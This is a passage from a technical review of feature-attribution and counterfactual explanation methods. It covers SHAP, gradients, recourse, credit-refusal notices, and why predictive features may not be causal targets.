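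A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin has a specificity and a sensitivity of 0.5. A user who always answers "lowers" has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Every way of guessing gives two numbers that add up to 1. The theorem says that no rule based on the scores can do better:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

It needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around the case, and the baseline must include some values outside the range the user is asking about. A single training example outside the range is enough. Second, the possible models must include ones that combine the behaviour in question inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second assumption if they use the common ReLU unit, which turns negative inputs into zero and passes positive ones through. Linear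 models don't meet it, because their slope is the same everywhere.

The proof constructs two models with the same scores. Suppose the case is at $x = 0$, the user cares about values from −1 to 1, and the baseline is the single point $x = 3$. Model A is $f(x) = x$ from −1 to 1, then falls in a straight line to 0 at $x = 3$. Model B is $f(x) = -x$ from −1 to 1, then rises in a straight line to 0 at $x = 3$. Both models predict 0 for the case and the baseline, so the contribution is 0 in both, even though increasing $x$ slightly from 0 raises model A's prediction and lowers model B's.

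The same argument works for any other score. For example, if both lines end at −5 instead of 0, the feature's contribution is +5 in both models. When the baseline is a whole population, the proof involves tilting the outer line until the average prediction reaches the required value.

For any rule, let $p$ be the probability that it outputs "lowers" when given this score. The rule is correct for model B with probability $p$ and for model A with probability $1 - p$. Its worst-case sensitivity and specificity can't be higher than these probabilities, so they can't add up to more than 1.

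The same construction works for other questions, such as whether the model responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trial eligibility rules in which Liu and colleagues took near-zero Shapley values to mean that a rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit. A feature can have a score of zero whether the model is flat or steep, so that conclusion needs other evidence.

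The theorem concerns what a user can safely conclude from the scores without knowing more about the model. The scores for a particular trained network may still be useful, since the worst model in a large class may be nothing like the one a bank has trained. But the theorem still holds when all the possible models have a limit on their slope, which is how fast their output can change, because the outer lines in the construction don't need to be steep.

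### How often the sign is wrong

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign misleads on average, rather than in the worst case, for a class of models too simple for the theorem to cover. These models have one feature and the form $f(x) = ax^n - x$, where $n$ is fixed at 2 or more and $a$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.

Take $n = 2$, a case at $x = 1$, and a baseline population in which $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.75. The contribution and the slope at the case are then

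$$\phi = a(1 - 0.75) - 1 = 0.25a - 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f'(1) = 2a - 1$$

The contribution is positive only if $a$ is above 4, but the slope is positive whenever $a$ is above 0.5. In about 31% of draws, $a$ falls between these values, so the score is negative even though raising $x$ would raise the prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the score and the slope have opposite signs more than a quarter of the time for every power $n$, as long as $x^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1 in the baseline. A user who knew the form of the model could still use the score to solve for $a$ and work out the slope, but the sign of the score alone is not a reliable guide to the direction.

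The researchers then turned to neural networks trained on five tables of data, covering wines, credit applications, chess positions, proteins and abalone, and on three standard image collections. For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and explained 20 test examples. To find the right direction for a feature, they made 20 copies of the example and spread the feature's value evenly from 10% of its full range below the original to 10% above. If the upper half of the copies had a higher average output than the lower half, they counted raising the feature as correct. They then tried to predict the correct direction from the score by recommending an increase whenever the score was above a threshold, and repeated this for 40 thresholds.

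SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case) sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on the images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were fairly simple functions, so that the slope at a point was a reasonable guide to how the function behaved nearby.

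The test puts SHAP at an unnecessary disadvantage because it applies a threshold to the raw score, which ignores whether the feature's value is above or below the average. Even with a linear model, this rule could do little better than chance, although the corrected score would always give the right direction. This may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was the minimum of every feature than when it was the mean. No value lies below the minimum, so the sign of the score is then always right in a linear model. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against reading directions from signs, as other researchers had been doing, but weaker evidence about what a careful user could learn from the scores.

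### Small steps and simple models

The gradient reliably shows which way to move a feature if the change is small enough. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can always distinguish a model that responds to a tiny change in a feature from one that barely does, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients still have no guarantee of doing better than guessing. In the opening example, the gradient at $x = 2$ is $3 - 2 \times 2 = -1$, so lowering $x$ slightly raises the prediction. But the gradient doesn't show how far to lower it, and moving below $x = 1$ makes the prediction lower than it was at the start. It also doesn't show how small a change has to be for the gradient to be reliable, which depends on the model.

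For some models, the range in which the gradient is reliable is too small to be useful. A decision tree's output is flat between its cut-off points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025, revised November 2026), Günther, Szabados and colleagues prove that tiny wiggles are enough to make the gradient uninformative even when a model is almost exactly linear. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ stays within 0.001 of a straight line, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. Where the slope is −9, someone following the gradient would lower $x$ to raise the prediction, although raising $x$ by 0.1 would raise it by about 0.1.

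Here the contribution is the better guide. With a baseline of 0, it differs from $x$ by at most 0.001, so dividing it by $x$ gives a slope close to 1 unless $x$ is very small. Something similar is true with many features if the model's predictions always stay within $\varepsilon$ of a linear model's. Each interventional score is an average of differences between two predictions, and each prediction is off by at most $\varepsilon$, so the score is within $2\varepsilon$ of the weight times the distance from the average. If that product is larger than $2\varepsilon$, the corrected score gives the right direction for any move large enough to outweigh the deviations from linearity. However, the user has to know that the model is nearly linear and can't learn this from the scores.

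Günther and colleagues study this dependence on background knowledge in general. They start with all the models the user considers possible that make the observed prediction for the case, then keep only those that would also get the observed explanation. The explanation tells the user something about how the model treats other cases if and only if, on some random sample of those cases, the remaining models can produce fewer patterns of predictions than the original set could.

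By this definition, gradients are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if the user knows a limit on the slope and on how fast it changes. Interventional SHAP scores are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative if the user knows a limit on the depth. The scores for a case depend only on the average prediction and on the predictions for points that share at least one feature value with the case. When features are continuous, other people almost never share an exact value with the case. A deep enough tree can put each of these people in a separate tiny region and predict anything for them without changing the scores. A tree of depth $K$ has at most $2^K$ regions, so it can do this for only a limited number of people. If the depth is unlimited, collecting more explanations doesn't help, because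 the same argument works for any finite number of explanations.

An explanation is informative if it rules out even one pattern of predictions, and that pattern may have nothing to do with the feature the user wants to change. Günther and colleagues call informativeness a necessary condition for a good explanation, but far from a sufficient one. Their negative results concern only what a user can conclude with certainty. A training procedure is unlikely to produce a tree that isolates each person in a tiny region with an arbitrary prediction, and they leave it to later research to work out what a user could conclude with high probability. They don't object to using the scores to explore data or find bugs. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend giving people some information about the model's complexity along with the explanation.

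Another approach is to estimate direction separately from importance. *φ-Table* (2025) describes a test of this on artificial data with known rules, where two features had a steady upward or downward effect and another had a symmetric, curved one. The procedure ranked features by their average absolute SHAP value, then fitted a linear model to the original model's outputs and computed a confidence interval for each coefficient. Over 100 repetitions, it never got the sign wrong for the two features with a steady effect. It also found no clear direction for many of the features SHAP had ranked near the top. These estimates describe a whole population, so a feature with no overall direction can still have a clear best direction for each person.

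### Neighbours who need opposite advice

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, consider what happens when two nearly identical people need to move their features in opposite directions. They call an attribution recourse sensitive if a person can get the result they want by changing their features in the direction of the scores, no further than they are able to. This standard is generous because the scores can be of any size, any direction that works is acceptable, and the scores can be anything if no change within reach would work. They also want continuity, which means that a small change in a person's features causes only a small change in the scores, so that similar people get similar advice.

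Suppose a model computes $f(x) = x^2$ and accepts anyone with a result of at least 1, and that nobody can move $x$ by more than 1. An applicant at $x = 0.1$ can be accepted by moving up 0.9 to $x = 1$, but can't move down to $x = -1$ because it is 1.1 away. This applicant's score therefore has to be positive if its sign is to show which way to move. An applicant at $x = -0.1$ can only be accepted by moving down, so the score has to be negative.

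The score must be positive for every $x$ just above 0 and negative for every $x$ just below it, so if it is continuous, it must be 0 at $x = 0$. But an applicant at 0 can be accepted by moving 1 in either direction, and a score of 0 doesn't indicate which way to move, so no attribution method can have both properties for this model.

| | Applicant at −0.1 | Applicant at 0 | Applicant at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
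| Shortest move that leads to acceptance | −0.9 | −1 or +1 | +0.9 |
| Contribution (baseline 0) | +0.01 | 0 | +0.01 |
| Gradient | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

The contribution is continuous, but it is the same for two applicants who need opposite advice. The gradient gives both of them the right direction and fails only at 0. A counterfactual explanation reports the shortest move, which is right for every applicant, but the advice jumps from −0.9 to +0.9 between two applicants who are 0.2 apart.

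Fokkema and colleagues prove that for almost any definition of what the person wants, some continuous model has this problem. Their practical example is a website that checks the contrast of profile photos. Its model squares the difference in average brightness between the person in the photo and the background, and accepts the photo if the result is large enough. For one rejected photo, darkening the background would have worked. But LIME, SHAP, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients each gave every pixel the same score. Following those scores would mean brightening or darkening the whole photo evenly, which doesn't change the contrast.

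This theorem covers more methods than the one by Bilodeau and colleagues, since it applies to every kind of attribution, including the shortest move. But it guarantees an error only around points where the right advice switches, whereas Bilodeau and colleagues' result can affect any case. For an applicant at $x = 0.5$, the contribution and the gradient both point the right way. Switching points are probably common, though. Fokkema and colleagues expect them in most models more complicated than a linear one, including decision trees, neural networks and linear models with a squared feature added.

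They discuss several ways round the result:

- Give up continuity. Recourse is the purpose of the exercise, so they would put it first and let the advice jump where it has to. The switching points themselves may be rare, but many people can be close to one.
- Use a model whose accepted region is convex, so that every point on a straight line between two accepted points is also accepted. The shortest move then changes smoothly from person to person. Linear models qualify, but $x^2$ does not, because it accepts −1 and 1 and rejects everything between them.
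- Describe the change in terms of a more abstract feature in which the model is linear. For the photo, this might be the contrast itself instead of the brightness of each pixel.
- List all the directions that work. The applicant at 0.1 would see "up", the applicant at −0.1 would see "down", and an applicant at 0 would see both.

The list seems the most useful of these for someone who has to act, because it lets whoever knows which change is easier make the choice. Writing it down requires more than one score per feature.

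Continuity concerns small changes in the applicant, but the model can change too, for instance when a bank retrains it. Equally accurate models can rank strongly correlated features in different orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that, when this happens, no method can rank all the features, stay faithful to each model and give the same ranking for every model.

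### Running the model again

Anyone who can run the model can find out which way to move a feature by changing its value and looking at the new prediction. Bilodeau and colleagues did this to get the correct answers for grading the attribution methods, running the model 20 times per feature. On tabular data, their SHAP settings required about 50,000 runs per example, while the direct method would have taken 200 for a table with ten features.

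They also work out what a guarantee costs, using the question of whether the model responds to a feature at all. The test picks random points within the range of interest and reports a response if the output changes at any of them. It never reports a response that isn't there, but it can miss one. How often it does so depends on how fast the output can change, because a function with a limited slope can't rise and fall again within a very narrow gap. If $L$ is the steepest possible slope, $\delta$ the width of the range and $\varepsilon$ the smallest change worth detecting, then $n$ runs of the model give a sensitivity of

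$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Suppose the slope is never more than 1, and the user wants to detect a change of 1% in the output when a feature moves by up to 5%. Each run then has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five runs are enough for a sensitivity above 90%. If ten features can all change at once, the chance per run falls to 0.4 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 10,000. Bilodeau and colleagues give this example, for ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and estimate that it requires roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, and they prove that no method that treats the model as a black box can do much better in the worst case. An ordinary computer can still handle ten features, but the number of runs soon becomes impractical as more are added.

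Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, use direct querying to explain credit refusals to applicants. For each feature, they list the values the person could change it to, run the model on each, and report the share that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one, so the score for loans is 2/3. The guarantor feature scores 1 because finding a guarantor would always lead to approval. Age scores 0 because the applicant can't change it.

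They compared this with the usual practice in American consumer lending, which is to send rejected applicants a list of up to four features with the highest attribution scores. One of their tests used a logistic regression model and 5,842 records from the credit-scoring company FICO. In 77.3% of the SHAP lists and 92.7% of the LIME lists, changing any one listed feature could not have reversed the decision. Much of this was unavoidable, since 59% of the rejected applicants could not have been approved by changing any single feature. But among the 41% who could, only slightly more than half had such a feature on their SHAP list. Removing the features that nobody can change, as in the second step of the usual recipe, raised that share to nearly three-quarters.

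Another test shows that a real model's output can change direction as a feature increases, as $x(3 - x)$ does. Cheon and colleagues trained XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, on a larger set of credit records, and tried 500 values of each changeable feature for each of 23,459 rejected applicants. SHAP listed monthly income for 48.1% of them. Changing income alone could reverse the decision in 20.6% of those lists, and in 10.7% of cases the only change that worked was lowering it. One applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 would have been approved only by earning at least 581 less. Another was using 99% of their available credit, and would have been approved at 66% but not at 55%. A list of features would probably have led both applicants to make a change that didn't work, even if it named the right features.

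A responsiveness score doesn't show a direction either, but the model runs used to compute it do, and a lender could report that direction along with the amount of change needed. Applicants usually can't work this out themselves because the lender has the model. Changing one feature at a time also misses some routes to approval. In the FICO test, 36.8% of the rejected applicants could have been approved only by changing two or more features together. Finding those combinations without trying them all requires a search, which is what counterfactual explanation methods do.

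## How do methods that search for a change directly compare?

A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, usually the nearest one, that gets the prediction the person wants. For a rejected loan applicant, it might be the same application with $5,000 more income. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining automated decisions this way because people can use these explanations without understanding how the model works. The search also returns the change itself, so there is no need to work out a recommendation from scores.

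### The nearest input with a different result

Wachter and colleagues use the same kind of procedure that trains a model, but they keep the model's weights fixed and adjust the input instead. Write $x$ for the person's features, $x'$ for the changed version, $y'$ for the desired prediction and $d$ for a measure of distance. The search solves

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$$

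The squared term penalises missing the target, and the distance term penalises moving far from the original. The software finds the best $x'$ for one value of $\lambda$, raises $\lambda$, and repeats until the prediction is close enough to $y'$. It also starts from several random points, because a search can get stuck at a change that is better than similar changes but isn't the smallest one. The changes found from different starting points can serve as a list of alternatives.

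A distance that covers both dollars and years needs a common scale. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$, the median absolute deviation, measures how far people typically are from the median of feature $k$. Adding up absolute differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that a scale like this reflects the lender's data rather than the applicant's circumstances. A year in the job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in another's. They would prefer to measure the money, effort or time a change takes, but this varies from person to person and the lender usually doesn't know it.

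The choice of costs can decide the answer. Take again the lender whose risk score goes up by 2 for each overdue bill and by 0.5 for each credit card, and the applicant with 2 overdue bills and 7 cards. The applicant's risk score is 7.5. Suppose the lender approves anyone with a score of 5 or less. Three changes are just enough, in the sense that leaving out any part of them would mean another refusal:

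| Change | Cost if a bill is twice as hard as a card | Cost if a bill is five times as hard | Cost if a card is five times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay one bill and close one card | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Close five cards | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Pay both bills | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Each change is the cheapest in one column, but the contributions (+2 for bills and +2.5 for cards) are the same in every column.

The nearest input may also be one that could never occur. Image models can change their answer after alterations too small for a person to see, and Wachter and colleagues point out that these alterations are counterfactuals. They suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the range of real ones, so a search has to look for an input that is possible as well as close. The WhatIf method does this by returning only cases from the training data. Another method, MOC, can propose new combinations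 of feature values, and balances closeness, realism and the number of changed features. Fernandes Machado and Huang compared the two methods on 1,000 synthetic car-insurance policies. MOC's suggestions were closer to the original policies, but 26% of them missed the target prediction, while all of WhatIf's met it.

### Changes that a person can make

The basic search can change a person's age or race. Wachter and colleagues tried it on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades, and in some of the results for Black students, the search changed their race. This is evidence that the model uses race, but students can't use it as advice.

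Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, put the limits into the problem itself. They define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering features that are within their control. For a person with features $x$, they look for the action $a$ that solves

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + a) = +1 \ \text{ and } \ a \in A(x)$$

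where +1 means approval and $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to this person. Age can't change, education can only go up, and the number of credit cards has to stay a whole number. For a linear model, standard software for integer programming (optimisation over whole-number choices) either finds the cheapest action or proves that none exists. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person.

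The proof matters because an ordinary search can miss a change that would work, and an attribution doesn't show whether one exists. Ustun and colleagues show that even the most accurate possible model can leave people without recourse, for instance if approval requires a "yes" on every feature and one person has a permanent "no". They found a milder version of this problem when they trained several logistic regression models on records of 30,000 credit card customers. Each model had a penalty of a different strength on the size of its weights, which pushes some weights to zero. The penalty made little difference to accuracy. With a weak penalty everyone had recourse, but a strong one removed many of the features that people could change and left some customers without recourse. Among those who still had recourse, the typical person had to move at least one feature by 39 percentiles, up from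 20. The obstacle was a feature recording whether the customer had ever defaulted, and they suggest recording recent defaults instead.

Their method can also list the easiest action for each combination of features. One customer could get credit by raising the latest payment from $0 to $790, or by raising it to $515 and having one more month with a zero balance. But the search doesn't correct the model's flaws. For a 28-year-old in another dataset, the list includes having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, which no lender would want to encourage.

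For nonlinear models, Ustun and colleagues suggest fitting a linear model around the person's case, as LIME does, and searching that model for a change. This may find a change that works, but it can't prove that none exists.

### A contrast with the average

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values don't show people how to act because they explain why the prediction is $f(x)$ rather than the average prediction, while a rejected applicant wants to know why it isn't an approval. In the example with bills and cards, the average risk score is 3, so the applicant's contributions account for a gap of 4.5, but the score would only have to fall by 2.5 for approval. Kumar and colleagues add that there may be no possible person whose prediction equals the average.

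Their own example is the model $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the average prediction is 0. A person at $x = 1$ has a Shapley value of +2 and a prediction of 2, which is the highest this model can produce. The previous section showed that a score can suggest changing a feature in the wrong direction. In this example, raising or lowering $x$ reduces the prediction, and the Shapley value doesn't indicate that.

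Kumar and colleagues doubt that it is enough to replace the average with a case that has the desired outcome as the baseline, because the Shapley value would still be an average over many partial changes. Suppose that one lender approves anyone with a guarantor or a savings account, and another requires both. An applicant has neither, and the baseline is an approved applicant who has both. If approval is 1 and refusal is 0, the lack of a guarantor and the lack of a savings account each contribute −1/2 at both lenders. Yet opening a savings account would be enough for approval at the first lender and would achieve nothing by itself at the second.

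### One flood-insurance policy

Fernandes Machado and Huang used the case of the flood-insurance policyholder from the opening section to compare attributions with a search for changes. Only four of the ten entries in the SHAP list were for features the policyholder could change, and their values added up to about −0.002. The building has a crawlspace below ground level, it isn't elevated, and its contents are on the lowest floor. The search could change these three features and held the model's other eight fixed. The aim was to lower the predicted loss ratio by about 10%, from 0.40 to 0.36.

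| Change | Predicted loss ratio | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Elevate the building and remove the crawlspace | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Elevate the building | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Turn the crawlspace into a finished basement and move some contents upstairs | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Turn the crawlspace into a finished basement and elevate the building | 0.17 | 0.38 |

All four changes meet the target. LIME gave by far its largest weight to the crawlspace and left elevation out of its top ten, although elevating the building would meet the target on its own. The table also shows that removing the crawlspace as well as elevating the building leaves the prediction higher than elevating it alone, an interaction that a list of separate scores can't show.

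The upper bounds in the last column are a reason for caution about the search. Each is the top of a range that should contain the actual loss ratio for at least 80% of policyholders, and all four are above 0.36. Fernandes Machado and Huang worry that searches often end up where the model had little training data, so a promising prediction may be an error. The ranges don't fully protect against this, because the 80% figure holds for policyholders drawn at random, while a search picks cases with low predictions. In their car-insurance data, where the model was less uncertain, only between 0.2% and 3.8% of the changes suggested by four search methods had an upper bound within the target. Those changes involved 2.7 features on average, compared with 1.4 for the rest.

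The flood comparison is one illustrative case, so it can't show how often SHAP and a search point to different changes. The loss ratios are the model's predictions, and no one tested them by elevating actual buildings.

### Counterfactual cases as the baseline

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, try to get the benefits of a search while keeping a simple list of scores. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, computes ordinary interventional scores but gives each person a separate baseline. A rejected applicant's baseline consists of the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model would accept.

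Suppose the baseline for the applicant with 2 overdue bills and 7 cards is a single accepted person with 1 bill and 6 cards. The contributions become +2 for bills and +0.5 for cards, so bills now rank first. The total is 2.5, exactly the fall the applicant needs. If the accepted person has 2 bills and 2 cards instead, the contributions are 0 for bills and +2.5 for cards. With both people in the baseline, the contributions are +1 and +1.5. These are averages of the two plans, and they no longer show that either plan would work alone.

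Counterfactual SHAP also gives each feature a direction, which is "up" if the accepted cases have a higher average value than the person and "down" if they have a lower one. This solves much of the problem with signs, but not when there are accepted cases on both sides of the person. In the earlier example, the model accepts anyone with $x^2 \ge 1$, and the applicant at 0.1 has to move up. If half the accepted cases are at 1 and half at −1, their average is 0, which is below 0.1, so the applicant's direction is "down".

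To test the method, Albini and colleagues trained XGBoost models on two credit datasets and one wine-quality dataset, then simulated people acting on the explanations. Each simulated person changed only the top few features with positive scores, moving them in the given direction and dividing the change among them at random, until the decision changed. The size of the total change was measured as the sum of the percentiles moved. The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with the strongest competing method, SHAP with a baseline of all the training cases that get the desired prediction. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller total change, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one.

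| Features changed | Home equity credit | LendingClub | Wine quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | −7.8 | +7.9 |
| 2 | +3.7 | +1.6 | +15.3 |
| 3 | +6.3 | +5.0 | +15.2 |
| 4 | +5.1 | +9.8 | +12.0 |
| 5 | +6.4 | +17.1 | +9.7 |

Counterfactual SHAP usually does better, but by modest margins, and it does worse on both credit datasets when people change only one feature. It also needs a reasonable number of accepted cases as its baseline. With only the nearest accepted case, the result for home equity credit with five features fell to −31.7.

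Some of Counterfactual SHAP's advantage may come from better directions of change rather than from its scores. Ordinary SHAP doesn't indicate whether to raise or lower a feature, so Albini and colleagues gave each feature one direction for everybody, based on how the feature correlates with the outcome. Counterfactual SHAP's directions were specific to each person. A test that gave both methods the same directions would show how much of the advantage comes from the scores.

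The test also compares attributions only with each other. An exact search that ranked changes by the same measure could never do worse than any of them, because it would consider every change the simulated people could make. The case for Counterfactual SHAP therefore has to be that a short list leaves people some choice about how to act on it. No one knows whether real people would act like the simulated ones.

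### Necessary and sufficient changes

Counterfactual SHAP would also produce the same scores for the two lenders with different rules about guarantors and savings accounts, if its baseline were the applicant who has both. The lenders differ in whether a change is sufficient, meaning enough by itself, or necessary, meaning that nothing works without it.

Kumar and colleagues use an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton to show that people care about this difference. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has at least one of two mutations. People asked why its wings are long would rather mention the temperature, which is necessary, than a mutation that the other one could replace. For a beetle with both mutations, and a baseline with neither the mutations nor the temperature, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This order is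 sensible, but a score of 1/6 doesn't show that removing one mutation would change nothing.

Counterfactuals can supply the missing information. Albini and colleagues describe two earlier methods, by Mothilal and colleagues and by Sharma and colleagues, that generate a set of counterfactuals and score each feature by how often it changes. If a feature changes in all of them, changing it seems necessary to reverse the decision. The responsiveness score from the previous section instead measures sufficiency, because it counts the values of one feature that would reverse the decision without any other change.

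| For the savings account | Either one is enough | Both are required |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (baseline has both) | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Share of smallest successful changes that include it | 1/2 | 1 |
| Is it sufficient alone? | Yes | No |

Albini and colleagues point out that frequency can give a high score to a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one the model uses. Realistic accepted applicants will differ from the rejected one in both features, so both will count as changed. The conditional Shapley value has the same problem. Restoring the ignored feature's old value would still leave the applicant accepted, so checking for this would remove the feature from the count.

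### The reasons that a lender must give

American law has required lenders to explain credit refusals since long before SHAP existed. Regulation B, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, requires a lender that turns down an application to notify the applicant and state specific reasons. Barocas and colleagues quote the central requirement that the lender must disclose the actual reasons and may not leave out any "principal reason". The regulation's sample form includes reasons such as "length of employment" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested".

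The rule doesn't require these reasons to work as advice, even though they look like advice. Its official interpretation, first published in 1985, suggests two ways to choose them. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Neither method checks whether improving on a factor would lead to approval. For a linear scorecard, comparing with all applicants gives the same ranking as a Shapley value, so the notice to the applicant with 2 bills and 7 cards would list cards first. Comparing with applicants who just passed is more like Counterfactual SHAP. Barocas and colleagues say it isn't clear whether lenders use either method.

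The notice doesn't have to give a direction or an amount. According to the official interpretation, a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. If the model's response to that feature rises and then falls, the applicant can't tell whether the value was too low or too high.

Barocas and colleagues argue that this vagueness partly reflects a different purpose. A principal reason justifies a decision, and the law that requires the notices prohibits discrimination. An applicant who lost points for something they can't change may need to know that to contest the refusal, but a search for feasible changes would leave it out. Worse, a list of feasible changes could persuade people that the decision depended on things under their control. Wachter and colleagues accept that a counterfactual with race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. Ustun and colleagues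 propose adding a list of feasible changes to the notice, which would give the applicant both kinds of information.

Even an exact list of changes can mislead an applicant who follows it. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant may spend a year meeting a target that no longer applies. Wachter and colleagues suggest treating a counterfactual as a promise that the lender must honour. The target may also not match what the applicant wants. Barocas and colleagues describe a borrower who wants a loan only at a low interest rate but learns how to qualify for one at a high rate.

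A more basic difficulty is that one action can change several features at once. Barocas and colleagues give the example of income and length of employment. Suppose a lender gives 1 point for every $10,000 of income and 1 point for every year in the current job, and approves applicants with 8 points. Someone who earns $40,000 and has been in the job for 3 years has 7 points, so the counterfactual is to earn $10,000 more. If the applicant does this by moving to a new job that pays $50,000, the total falls to 5, because time in the job resets to zero. Staying in the old job for another year, without a raise, would bring the total to 8.

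The notice might not have mentioned length of employment. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must stay the same, or asking for a slightly larger change than necessary as a buffer. Neither would have helped an applicant whose only way to earn more was to change jobs. Predicting that a job change would also reduce length of employment requires knowing how the features affect one another, so some recourse methods add a causal model.

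## Why can a change that improves the prediction leave the outcome as it was?

Suppose the applicant in the last example stays in the old job for another year, reaches 8 points and gets the loan. The extra year improves the score but may not make the applicant any more likely to repay. An applicant who only wants the loan has no reason to care, and some people deliberately game models this way. For a doctor, though, lowering a patient's predicted risk of death is useless unless the actual risk falls too.

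Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, observe that people who use explanations to find intervention targets typically assume that if the model's output changes, the real outcome will change too. Sarpong and Commey report similar misreadings in published applied papers, including the claim that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon" because its score is higher.

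A feature only has to be associated with the outcome, alone or in combination with other features, to be useful for prediction. It doesn't have to cause the outcome. Four arrangements commonly produce a useful predictor that is useless as a target for action:

| Arrangement | Causal graph | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden confounder | Unmeasured cause → feature, unmeasured cause → outcome | Library visits and exam scores |
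| Redundancy with true causes | Measured cause → feature, measured cause → outcome | Advertising aimed at customers who already use a product heavily |
| Consequence of the outcome | Outcome → feature | A symptom of a disease |
| Common effect (collider) | Feature → third variable ← outcome | Breakfast before a blood test for diabetes |

None of these graphs has an arrow from the feature towards the outcome, so changing the feature doesn't change the outcome, though it can still change the prediction.

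### A simulated subscription business

*Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, shows two of these arrangements in a simulated company that sells subscriptions. The colleagues include Scott Lundberg, who also co-wrote the paper that introduced SHAP. The team wrote formulas that generate 10,000 customers and determine how likely each one is to renew, so they could set a feature to a new value for everybody, run the formulas again and see the true effect.

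They trained an XGBoost model on eight features and withheld two others, the customer's need for the product and the number of bugs the customer runs into. Then they plotted each feature's SHAP scores against its values and compared the pattern with the feature's true effect.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP scores | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | More reports, more renewals | None |
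| Discount | Larger discount, fewer renewals | Slightly positive |
| Advertising spend | More spending, more renewals | None |
| Regional economy | Better economy, more renewals | Positive, much as the scores suggest |
| Sales calls | More calls, slightly more renewals | Positive, but larger than the scores suggest |

Discount, advertising and bugs reported had the highest average importance, so a manager who worked down the list of features would have started with the three most misleading ones.

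Bug reports look helpful because a hidden confounder, the customer's need for the product, affects both bug reports and renewal. Customers who need the product use it more, run into more bugs and are more willing to report them, and they are also more likely to renew. In the formulas, reporting a bug has no effect on renewal and running into one makes renewal slightly less likely, so a company that added bugs because of the scores would slightly lower its renewal rate.

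Discounts have the same hidden confounder, but it works in the opposite direction, because the sales staff give larger discounts to customers who seem less interested. By the formulas, a customer with a need of −1 gets a discount of 31% on average, and one with a need of +1 gets 19%. The extra 12 percentage points of discount raise the log odds of renewal by about 0.04, while the lower need directly reduces them by about 2.5. The model has no data on need, so it associates larger discounts with the drop that lower need causes.

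Something similar can happen when hospitals give extra care to patients at high risk. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, recount a case from Caruana and colleagues in which a model learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Hospital policy was to admit patients with asthma directly to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The missing variable, intensive care, lies between asthma and survival, so it isn't a confounder. But sending these patients home because of their low predicted risk would still be dangerous, because it would take away the care that made the risk low.

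The model estimated the economy's effect on renewal correctly because nothing in the simulation influences both the economy and renewal, and no other feature carries the same information. Apart from chance differences, customers in strong and weak economies are alike in every other respect, as they would be in a randomised experiment. Dillon and colleagues point out that features this independent are rare in ordinary business data, unless the company has run experiments.

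Another chart groups features by how much of their information about renewal overlaps. The economy looked independent of all the other measured features, but discounts and bug reports also looked fairly independent, because the variable that confounds them was not in the data. The chart therefore could not distinguish the feature that the model got right from two that it got wrong. In the story that accompanies the simulation, business partners who know how the sales staff behave provide the explanation.

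### Double machine learning

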